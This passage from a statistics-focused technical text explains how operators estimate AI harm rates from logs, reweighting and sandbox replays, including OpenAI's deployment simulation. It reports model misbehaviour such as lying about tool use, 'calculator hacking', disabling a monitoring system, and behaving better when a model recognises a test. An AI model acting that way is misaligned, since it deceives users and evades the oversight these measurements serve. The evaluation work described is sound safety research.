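In the running example, the log records one choice from a short list, and the probability of that choice is known exactly. Many AI logs have neither feature. If the operator treats a language model's whole response as the action, the number of possible actions is enormous, and each has a tiny probability that is hard to compute. The log can closely resemble the running example if the action is instead a choice made by the surrounding software, such as which model answers a request. The operator can then set the probabilities in advance.

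### Weights for whole responses

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of the response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the request and the tokens before it. For a response with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the importance weight is therefore also a product:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{new}(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})}.$$

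Small differences per token add up over a response. Suppose the logarithm of the token ratio averages 0.01 in the new policy's own responses, so the new policy makes each token about 1% more likely than the old one does. Over 500 tokens, the logarithms sum to 5 on average. This average sum, $D = E_{new}[\log w]$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' responses.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting accurate reweighting requires a sample of about $e^D$, and that much smaller samples fail. When $D = 5$, $e^D$ is about 150. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the theorem for rare events, with an error bound whose first term depends on the ratio $n/e^D$. To keep that term the same, the operator needs about 150 times as many records as it would if the two policies were identical.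 If responses were 1,000 tokens long, $D$ would be 10 and the factor would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

For a confidence interval, even the factor of 150 is too low. *Beyond exponential tilting* points out that the divergence averages the *logarithm* of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large weights, while the variance depends on their squares. The two requirements can therefore differ by any amount. If the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal, as a sum of many terms often is, the average squared weight is $e^{2D}$. The variance for 500 tokens is then about 22,000 times that of a direct test, at least for outcomes unrelated to the weight.

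Most logged responses would contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Under the same normal approximation, half the responses in the log have a weight below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and only about 6% have a weight above 1. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most token ratios are below 1 in text sampled from the old policy, so the weight typically shrinks as the text gets longer. If harm occurs mainly in long responses, the weighted estimate will usually be too low until the log includes a harmful response with a very large weight.

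Developers who train models on responses from earlier versions have the same problem, and some of them shrink the product. One method takes its $T$-th root, which turns a weight of $e^5$ into 1.01. *VESPO* (2026) objects that this gives a short and a long response the same weight if their tokens have the same average ratio, although their true weights can differ greatly. The root would do more damage to a harm rate estimate, because all weights would be close to 1 and the estimate would centre near the old policy's harm rate. Another method weights each token by its own ratio. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this corrects the probability of the next token but not the probability of the text before it.

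### Wrong token probabilities

The old policy's software can record each token's probability as it generates a response. The new policy didn't generate the logged responses, so the analyst has to feed them to the new model and read off the probability it gives each token, a method called teacher forcing. If the log lacks the old policy's probabilities, the analyst has to recompute those too.

Recomputed probabilities can differ from those used in the original sampling, even for the same model. Developers usually generate text with one program and compute probabilities for training with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* attributes the mismatch to differences in the programs' numerical routines, order of addition, and precision. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition,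 so the number of requests processed together can change a probability. Storing intermediate results at lower precision, which speeds up generation, can change it further.

These differences are usually small but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference in token probabilities but a maximum that could reach 1.0, meaning one program treated a token as nearly certain and the other as nearly impossible. A single such token can make the weight of a whole response badly wrong.

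Moderate errors in the token ratios also accumulate. Suppose the two policies are identical, so every weight should be 1, but each token ratio has an independent random error of about 5%. Over 500 tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{500}$, or about 1.1, and the ESS falls to about 29% of the log's size.

An operator can test for this by computing weights for a copy of the old policy, since any weight other than 1 must be an error. Landesberg and Narayan recommend two further checks: repeated calls should return the same probabilities, and the log-probability of the request and response together should equal the log-probability of the request plus that of the response given the request. Many operators can't run these checks because they lack access to teacher forcing. When Landesberg and Narayan ran their study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google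 did not offer it for their chat models, and Fireworks AI was the only host of open-weight models they found that supported it reliably.

### Responses the old policy could not write

Most text generators don't sample from the model's full distribution. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the usual cut-offs. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens at each step. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-*p* sampling keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. All other tokens get a probability of zero, so the log cannot contain a response that uses one of them at that step.

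Suppose the old and new policies use the same model, but only the old one has a top-*p* cut-off. If the excluded tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, the new policy has a $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, chance of writing 500 tokens without using any of them. More than 99% of its 500-token responses could therefore never appear in the log. An analyst who recomputes both policies' probabilities without the cut-off would not notice the problem, because every weight would be exactly 1, and the estimate would be the old policy's harm rate.

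*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes this failure of overlap in training and gives two remedies. One is to apply the old policy's cut-off to the new model. This is reasonable in training, but in an evaluation it would change the policy under test to one that can write only what the old policy could. The other remedy, which does suit an evaluation, is to collect the data with the cut-offs turned off.

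The analyst also has to use the sampler's actual probabilities, which depend on its temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. Developers don't always do this. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes, and found that 7 of the 55 sources that disclosed their sampling settings trained with an uncorrected mismatch. The paper also warns against relying on importance ratios to correct the mismatch. In its tests, 98% of the resulting drift in the model's randomness remained after one update with these ratios.

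### A test on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan expected stabilised weights to make it possible to evaluate language models from logs. Their study, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (December 2025, revised 2026), started with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and dropped 39 because of missing or unreliable probabilities. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The other four policies were a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with a modified prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model told to confuse and mislead the user. None used a top-*k* or top-*p* cut-off.

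The outcome was GPT-5's score for the quality of a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that cost about one-sixteenth as much scored every response, and the analysts calibrated its scores using a sample of GPT-5 scores. They compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five proportions of responses scored by GPT-5, repeating each combination 50 times.

The table shows the weights before and after stabilisation, which here means replacing them with a smoothed function of the cheap quality score.

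| Target policy | Raw ESS | Stabilised ESS | Logged responses typical of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the logging policy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The copy should have had an effective sample size (ESS) of 100%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect it fell short because of differences in how the programs split text into tokens, random variation in the hosting service, and rounding. For the larger model, the raw weights spanned 130 orders of magnitude.

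The ESS was high after stabilisation, but the estimates put only 47% of policy pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With raw weights, SNIPS put 38% in the right order.

The high ESS helps explain this. When the ESS is 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.22, so reweighting can move the average score by at most 0.22 of the scores' standard deviation. The estimates for different policies must therefore stay fairly close to the logging policy's average. This probably also explains why stabilisation cut the typical error from 0.16 to 0.025 without improving the ranking. The error figures exclude the unhelpful policy, and estimates near the logging policy's average have little error when the remaining policies are about as good as the logging policy.

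### Why these intervals were wide

The 95% intervals for SNIPS were valid but so wide that they were nearly useless. They contained the true value 98% of the time, whereas the intervals in the running example fell far short of 95%. But the typical standard error was 0.18, so the SNIPS intervals extended about 0.36 on either side of the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The difference comes from how common the outcome is. Suppose a log from the running example has only one B record, which is harmless and has a weight of 500. If every response scores 0.75 for quality, the B record's weighted score is $500 \times 0.75 = 375$, while every other record's is about 0.7. The IPS formula then gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points for average quality. When we estimate the harm rate from the same log, the B record's weighted harm is $500 \times 0 = 0$, and the standard error is 0.03 points.

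A huge weight always affects the standard error when the outcome is common, but when the outcome is a rare harm, it does so only if it falls on a harmful record. Good coverage for average quality is therefore no evidence that the same method will have good coverage for a harm rate.

The variance formula probably also contributed to the high coverage. For weighted estimates, Landesberg and Narayan base the variance on $w_i R_i - \hat V$, where $R_i$ is the score. This suits IPS, but SNIPS usually needs $w_i(R_i - \hat V)$. If every response scored 0.75, SNIPS would give exactly 0.75 in every log, so a standard error of 3.7 points would be far too large.

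### Measuring overlap through typical responses

Because a high ESS had misled them, Landesberg and Narayan propose a different measure of overlap. For each response, they compute the average surprisal (negative log probability) of its tokens under the target policy. They call a response typical if this average is no higher than the 90th percentile for the target's own responses. Their measure is the share of *logged* responses that are typical, which the last column of the table above shows. They advise against relying on reweighted logs if this share is below 70%, and only the copy reached that level.

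The measure comes from a lower limit on the standard error of weighted estimates. For any set of request–action pairs, let $\alpha$ be the share of the new policy's traffic that falls in the set, $\beta$ the share of the old policy's traffic that does, and $\sigma$ the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any pair in the set. Then

$$SE \ge \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2},$$

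where $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the two policies spread their traffic within the set.

Landesberg and Narayan report that limited overlap raised this limit by a factor of 24 to 61 for the three altered policies and 1.9 for the copy. In the formula with $\alpha = 0.9$, the shares of typical responses in the table account for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1. The rest must come from uneven weights *within* the typical responses, although Landesberg and Narayan attribute the increase mainly to the small share of typical responses. The modified prompt had the highest share of typical responses among the altered policies but also the largest factor, 61.

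The measure would fail in the running example because the log would easily pass the 70% test, even though action B causes 91% of the harm. B makes up 5% of the new policy's traffic, so it isn't typical, and typical actions make up 99.99% of the log. The formula is more useful if we apply it to the risky action. For B, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.0001$, $\sigma = 0.4$ and $\chi^2 = 0$. With 10,000 records, the standard error must be at least 2.0 percentage points, close to the true 2.24. An operator can do this calculation before collecting any labels by assuming a plausible harm probability for each risky action.

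To separate the effect of poor overlap from that of wrong probabilities, Landesberg and Narayan also simulated token sequences with exact weights. For medium and large differences between the policies, the share of typical sequences fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, and the error of IPS grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. Recording exact probabilities would therefore not be enough for long responses. But the simulated outcome depended only on the first token, so an analyst who knew this could have weighted by that token alone instead of by the product over all tokens, much as Bottou and colleagues did with the displayed advertisements.

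### Comparison with fresh responses

Landesberg and Narayan compared the weighted estimates with a method that uses no weights. In that method, each target policy answers the same prompts, the cheap model scores the new responses, and the scores are corrected using the calibration. They also tested a "doubly robust" method, which adds a weighted correction from the log.

| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Coverage of 95% intervals | Typical standard error |
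|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, raw weights | 38% | 98% | 0.18 |
| IPS, stabilised weights | 47% | 99% | 0.10 |
| Fresh responses plus weighted correction | 94% | 99% | 0.024 |
| Fresh responses only | 94% | 86% (about 95% with a bootstrap) | 0.007 |

Adding the 4,961 logged responses to the fresh ones did not improve the ranking of policies by quality, and it roughly tripled the standard error.

The bootstrap worked well here because the main source of uncertainty was a curve fitted to a limited number of GPT-5 scores, and resampling can reproduce that uncertainty. Intervals computed as if the calibration were exact covered the truth only 15–52% of the time. Resampling the prompts, refitting the calibration in every resample and correcting its bias raised coverage to 93–99%.

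The calibrated scores for the unhelpful policy were too high by 0.31 on average, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 expert labels for each new policy to check the calibration. They also accept that reweighting may still work for short outputs, almost identical policies, and choices between tools.

### Methods that avoid response probabilities

Two methods from 2026 try to use old logs without multiplying token ratios. Xiang and colleagues compare responses by meaning instead of by probability. Their method, OTROPE, needs labelled responses from the old model and unlabelled ones from the new model. It works in four steps:

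1. Convert every prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
2. Choose nonnegative weights $w_i$, adding up to 1, that make the old responses resemble the new ones as closely as possible. The measure of closeness is the total distance needed to move one set onto the other.
3. Have one or more language models judge all the responses.
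4. Average the judges' scores for the new responses, then add the weighted average of the judges' errors on the old ones.

OTROPE was tested on human preference data, where the target was a model's win rate against a set of opponents. The table shows OTROPE's average error over ten repetitions, in percentage points, when it used a weighted combination of small judges.

| Target policy | Importance weighting | Judges plus importance-weighted correction | Judges plus unweighted correction | OTROPE |
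|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human responses | 26.3 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

The real probabilities were not available, so the importance weights in this comparison came from a classifier trained to tell old responses from new ones. The results therefore don't show how OTROPE would compare with exact weights.

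Errors of 1 to 10 percentage points may be acceptable for a win rate, but they are too large when the operator's threshold for harm is 0.5%. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value, but give no confidence interval. Convergence can also be slow, because part of the error shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $d_0$ is roughly the number of dimensions in which the embeddings vary. With ten dimensions, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many labels.

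The proof also assumes that the judges make similar errors on texts with similar embeddings. This assumption can fail for judgments of harm, because adding one option to a command may turn a safe deletion into a disastrous one while hardly changing the embedding.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that take many steps, such as browsing web pages to buy a product. A "world model" trained on the logs predicts what the agent will see after each action. The new agent then acts in this simulation, and a second component predicts its rewards. The method doesn't rely on standard text embeddings, because two observations that differ only by a negation can have similar embeddings but very different consequences.

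They tested the method on four benchmarks, covering question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. For each agent, they made progressively worse versions by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, and checked whether the estimates ranked the versions correctly. The method's average rank correlation with real performance was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The average was −0.61 for ordinary importance weighting and 0.48 for self-normalised importance weighting, but some of the self-normalised method's successes were artefacts of numbers too small for the computer to represent. The products of the policies' probability ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

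This is promising but limited evidence for ranking agents. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions, and the 95% interval for the weakest correlation, 0.67, ran from −0.91 to 1. A harm threshold requires accurate absolute values, and Liu and colleagues note that a rank correlation does not measure whether those values are right. If a world model is trained on a log with no records of action B, its predictions of what happens after B would be guesses.

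### Small sets of actions with recorded probabilities

Reweighting is much more likely to work when the software around the model makes a random choice from a short list and records its probability. The software might choose which of several models answers, whether an agent may run a command without asking, or how strict a content filter is. The model's response then counts as part of what happens after the action, so the weight depends only on the choice's probabilities under the old and new policies, and the operator doesn't have to compute any token probabilities.

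For example, a filter might give each request a risk score and refuse those at or above a threshold. The old policy picks the threshold at random from 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the operator wants to know the harm rate with a fixed threshold of 0.9. The threshold matters only through the decision to answer or refuse, so the records can be weighted by that decision. A request with a score of 0.65 gets an answer under three of the five thresholds, so its weight is 5/3 when it is answered. A request with a score of 0.3 always gets an answer, so its weight is 1. Only answered requests with scores of at least 0.8 but below 0.9 have a weight of 5. Weighting by the threshold instead would use only the records logged with a threshold of 0.9 and give each of them a weight of 5.

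This approach works only if the new policy chooses among the logged options and uses the same models. Each record must also contain only a few choices. If a conversation contains ten choices, each with a ratio of up to 5, the largest possible weight is $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

An operator who controls the random choice can take the risky action more often to learn about it. The next table repeats the running example for 10,000 requests, varying the old policy's probability of taking action B. The new policy still takes B in 5% of requests.

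| Old policy's probability of B | Weight of B | Expected harmful B records | Standard error of IPS (points) | Coverage of the bootstrap's normal 95% interval | Expected harms of all kinds in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 500 | 0.2 | 2.24 | 18% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2 | 0.71 | 86% | 12 |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | 0.23 | 94% | 30 |
| 5% | 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 95% | 110 |

At 1%, the bootstrap works well. A log with 12 harmful B records gives a standard error of about 0.18 points and one with 28 gives about 0.27, so most logs come close to the true value of 0.23. Exponential random weights again give nearly the same standard errors.

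The one-sided upper limit is still slightly too low, since the normal version covers the true harm rate about 92% of the time instead of 95%. But the operator would now wrongly approve the new policy in fewer than 0.01% of logs, down from 82%.

The extra B records also help if B turns out to be safe. If about 100 B records include no harm, a 95% upper limit on B's harm probability is about 3%, so B adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the new policy's harm rate. Adding the ordinary harms gives an upper limit of roughly 0.3% for the policy as a whole, and the operator can release it.

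Collecting this log causes about 20 harmful B actions, which affect real users, and raises the old policy's harm rate from 0.10% to 0.30% while the experiment runs. Serving the new policy directly to about 2,100 requests would give the same standard error and cause about 23 harms, so randomising the old policy is hardly any safer than a live test. However, the operator can use the randomised log to evaluate many other policies that choose among the same actions. Both approaches suit harms that are minor or reversible, such as an unhelpful refusal or a file that the user can restore. Neither is acceptable for a harm that must not happen even once, because each requires about 20 examples from live traffic.

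## Generating new responses instead of reweighting old ones

An operator who can run the new policy in a sandbox can replace the logged responses with fresh ones to the same requests and count the harms without exposing real users to them. Because the new policy generates these responses, every record has a weight of 1 and the operator needs no action probabilities. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison, fresh responses gave far better policy rankings than reweighted logs did.

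In the running example, replaying the 10,000 logged requests produces about 110 harms, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.10 percentage points instead of 2.24. With the exact interval described below, the operator can approve a policy at the 0.5% threshold if the replay contains 38 harms or fewer. The new policy would almost never pass, while a policy with a harm rate of 0.095% would produce about ten harms and almost always pass.

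### An interval for few or no harms

If the records are independent, the number of harms $K$ among $n$ responses has a binomial distribution. The exact 95% upper limit is the harm rate $V$ at which $K$ or fewer harms would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K} \binom{n}{j} V^j (1-V)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

With no harms, this reduces to $(1-V)^n = 0.05$, which gives the earlier limit of about $3/n$. An unseen record now has a weight of 1 instead of 500, so the limit for 10,000 responses is 0.03% instead of 15%, and 598 harmless responses are enough to bring the limit below 0.5%. The interval covers the true harm rate with at least the stated probability for every harm rate and sample size.

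A bootstrap fails completely when there are no harms. Every label $H_i$ is zero, so $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i G_i H_i$ is zero whatever random weights $G_i$ the analyst draws, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The table compares one-sided 95% upper limits for 10,000 responses:

| Harms observed | Exact binomial | Ordinary bootstrap | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.047% | 0.030% | 0.030% |
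| 2 | 0.063% | 0.050% | 0.047% |
| 10 | 0.170% | 0.150% | 0.157% |

This happens in published safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures how often a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches misbehaviour. Some of its results rest on only two to five cases of misbehaviour, and it warns that the bootstrap error bars can be misleadingly small or undefined where the monitor caught none.

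In the last column of the table, exponential weights give almost exactly the limit that the binomial method gives for one harm fewer. With $K$ harms, the harmful records' share of the total random weight follows a Beta$(K, n-K)$ distribution, while the exact limit is the 95th percentile of Beta$(K+1, n-K)$. If the analyst adds one invented harmful record to the data before drawing the weights, the two limits are identical, including the $3/n$ for zero harms. This agreement comes from the invented record, which represents harm that the sample may have missed. In the weighted log, the invented record would need the maximum weight of 500, and with no harmful B record the limit would again be about 15%.

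Dependence between records is harder to handle when no harms are observed. A bootstrap with one random weight per user doesn't help, because it also returns zero, and the data can't show whether harms would come in clusters. A cautious upper limit is based on the number of users instead of requests. If 100 users sent 100 requests each and none of the responses was harmful, at most about 3% of such users would see any harm, so the harm rate is also at most about 3%. Treating the requests as independent would give 0.03%. Replaying one request from each of many users avoids most of this loss of precision.

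### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of replay is from June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave:

1. They sampled user messages uniformly from conversations with an earlier model and kept each conversation up to that message.
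2. The new model wrote the next response.
3. Another language model, used as a grader, checked that response for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool.
4. The share of flagged responses was the forecast. After the release, they applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and froze revised forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the outcomes.

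In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. Over all 20 categories, including deceptive behaviour that the benchmark doesn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of the forecast rates as a factor of 1.5.

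For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed counts, and a one-sided test for an advantage gave $p = 0.66$. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 others, where its errors were larger than the actual changes. An operator doesn't know beforehand which categories will change.

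The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in flagged responses per 100,000. The intervals are exact 95% binomial intervals, calculated assuming each forecast used about 200,000 responses, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Sampling interval | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 179 to 218 | 206.8 |
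| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 11 to 22 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 19 to 33 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 314 to 365 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 112 to 144 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.4 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to search. Its observed rate was 21 times the forecast and eight times the upper end of the interval. On the same assumption, the intervals contain the observed rate in only 11 of the 20 categories. Small errors in the observed rates explain little of this shortfall. The binomial interval correctly measures the uncertainty in how often the model would misbehave in the simulation. Replaying ten times as many conversations would have made the intervals narrower and lowered their coverage further.

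### Errors that more replays cannot reduce

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Write $r(\text{new} \to \text{old})$ for the new model's rate on conversations from the old model's deployment, $r(\text{new} \to \text{new})$ for its rate on conversations from its own, and $r(\text{new})$ for its real rate after release. The total error is then a product:

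$$\frac{r(\text{new} \to \text{old})}{r(\text{new})} = \frac{r(\text{new} \to \text{old})}{r(\text{new} \to \text{new})} \times \frac{r(\text{new} \to \text{new})}{r(\text{new})}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed conversations. The second measures how far the replay environment differs from the real product, for instance in its software or tool outputs. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

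The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the responses with software that differed from the live product's. They have since fixed this. The finding is encouraging because an operator can repair software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next.

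Replaying old conversations can still give a wrong estimate if users' conversations have since changed. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the product's instructions may explain part of this. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent traffic. They also replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as an outside auditor might. With WildChat, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic.

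An operator can't calculate $r(\text{new} \to \text{new})$ before the release, but can replay the *old* policy on its own log and compare the result with the harm rate already observed there. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To judge whether such an error is only noise, OpenAI uses a large-sample approximation. If the true rates are equal, the ratio of the two observed rates should stay within a factor of

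$$\exp\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_{real}} + \frac{1}{k_{replay}}}\right)$$

about 90% of the time, where $k_{real}$ and $k_{replay}$ are the numbers of flagged responses. With 50 flags in each sample, the factor is 1.39, and with five in each it is 2.8. Most errors for disallowed content were consistent with noise, but several for misaligned behaviour were not.

OpenAI now compares the new model's replay with the old model's replay instead of with real traffic. If the simulated environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels. The distortion may differ, however, when the new model uses tools differently. The comparison also gives a relative change, while a harm threshold requires an absolute rate. Forecasts need to be checked after release, which is not always possible. By July 2026, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly validate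 its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

An operator can allow for these errors by requiring a safety margin. If the real harm rate might be five times the replayed one, the replay's upper limit must be below 0.1% to meet a threshold of 0.5%, which takes about 3,000 harmless responses instead of 600. Allowing for a factor of 21, as with calculator hacking, takes about 12,600. The size of the margin is a judgement based on past errors, so coverage is not guaranteed. No margin is large enough if the replay environment makes the harm impossible.

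### Grader errors and later turns

The comparison between forecast and outcome can't reveal errors in the graders, because the same graders produced both rates. Suppose a grader flags a share $s$ of harmful responses and, mistakenly, a share $f$ of harmless ones. The flagged rate is

$$sV + f(1-V).$$

With $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 0.1%, the new policy in the running example would have a flagged rate of 1.08%, very close to its true harm rate of 1.095%. A safe policy with a true rate of 0.095% would have a flagged rate of 0.19%, about twice the true rate. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, more than 99% of the flags would be false.

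Harms that the grader misses raise the zero-event limit. If the grader flags a fraction $s$ of harmful responses, finding no flags among $n$ responses shows only that $sV$ is below $3/n$, so the limit on the harm rate $V$ is $3/(sn)$. If the grader misses half of all harmful responses, the limit doubles. The operator has to estimate $s$ from known harmful examples, which may be easier to recognise than the harms that matter. Many of OpenAI's graders for deceptive behaviour read the model's written reasoning, so they would miss more of this behaviour if future models' reasoning contained less evidence of it.

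Harms that nobody has thought to define have no grader. Williams and colleagues looked for them with an automated audit, which they assumed would find any new kind of misbehaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% chance of missing one of them, they could use 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations to rule out new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. At that rate the sample would contain 20 expected examples, whereas a perfect grader for one known harm would need only three. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. The evidence that it works is one retrospective test, in which it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

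The simulation also covers only one response per conversation. In a real deployment, the new model's answer affects what the user writes next, and an early mistake may cause harm several turns later. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. For chat, the effect of changed conversations already includes some of this multi-turn effect, because conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment contain its own earlier answers.

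Agents are a harder case because their actions change files and services that later actions depend on. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the operator wants to measure. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' outputs. In a test on OpenAI's internal coding work, a judge at first mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool outputs and read-only network services.

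OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of this kind with 54,218 coding tasks. The grader flagged 34 Astra responses for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's flag rate was 0.063%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.043% to 0.088% if the tasks are independent. The grader flagged neither model at the next severity level, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The zero-event limit on the rate is 5.5 per 100,000 tasks, or 11 if the grader misses half the cases. The grader has never correctly flagged real traffic at this level, so its sensitivity there is known only from artificial tests.

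The model may also notice that the task is a replay and behave better than it would in real use. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Excluding tasks in which either model showed such signs barely changed the comparison, with Astra receiving 57% fewer serious flags instead of 53%. But this check misses cases in which a model recognises a test without writing that down. Chat replays look more realistic. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify conversations as real or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

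### Sampling where harm is common

Even a perfect replay is inefficient for very rare harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Importance weights can help here because the analyst now chooses the distribution that produces the data. In the running example, suppose the operator replays requests in a sandbox and makes the policy take action B half the time instead of 5%. Records with action B then have a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and all others have a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With 10,000 responses, the standard error falls from 0.10 to 0.05 percentage points. Without changing how often the policy takes action B, the same reduction would take four times as many responses.

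In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the probability that a model answers a given request harmfully. They draw responses from a distribution in which harmful ones are common, then reweight them to match the model under test. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful response about 95% of the time.

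Their study also shows that testing one response per request can miss harmful behavior. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 1.6% of 313 harmful requests led to a harmful answer when the model gave its single most predictable response. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. A replay that draws one random response per request is still unbiased, because the average over many requests estimates the harm rate. But a few clean answers to a dangerous request are weak evidence that the model handles that request safely.

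The method still requires a representative sample of requests. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Overlap also still matters. If the sampling distribution makes one kind of harm common but another even rarer than it is under the new policy, most samples will miss the second kind. Williams and colleagues suggest extending their simulation in future by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling.

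### Harms that appear only after the response

No user sees a replayed response, so it can't lead to a complaint, a financial loss or an injury. A grader can judge whether medical advice looks dangerous, but it can't observe whether a patient followed the advice and became ill. If the harm label records such an event, labels exist only for the old policy's responses, so the operator has to reweight them or run a live test. The operator has the same two options if it can't run the new policy outside the live product.

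A replay can still supply part of the answer. The operator can sort the new responses into types of action and count how often each type occurs. If the probability of harm depends only on the type, the harm rate is

$$V = \sum_a \pi_{new}(a)\, h(a),$$

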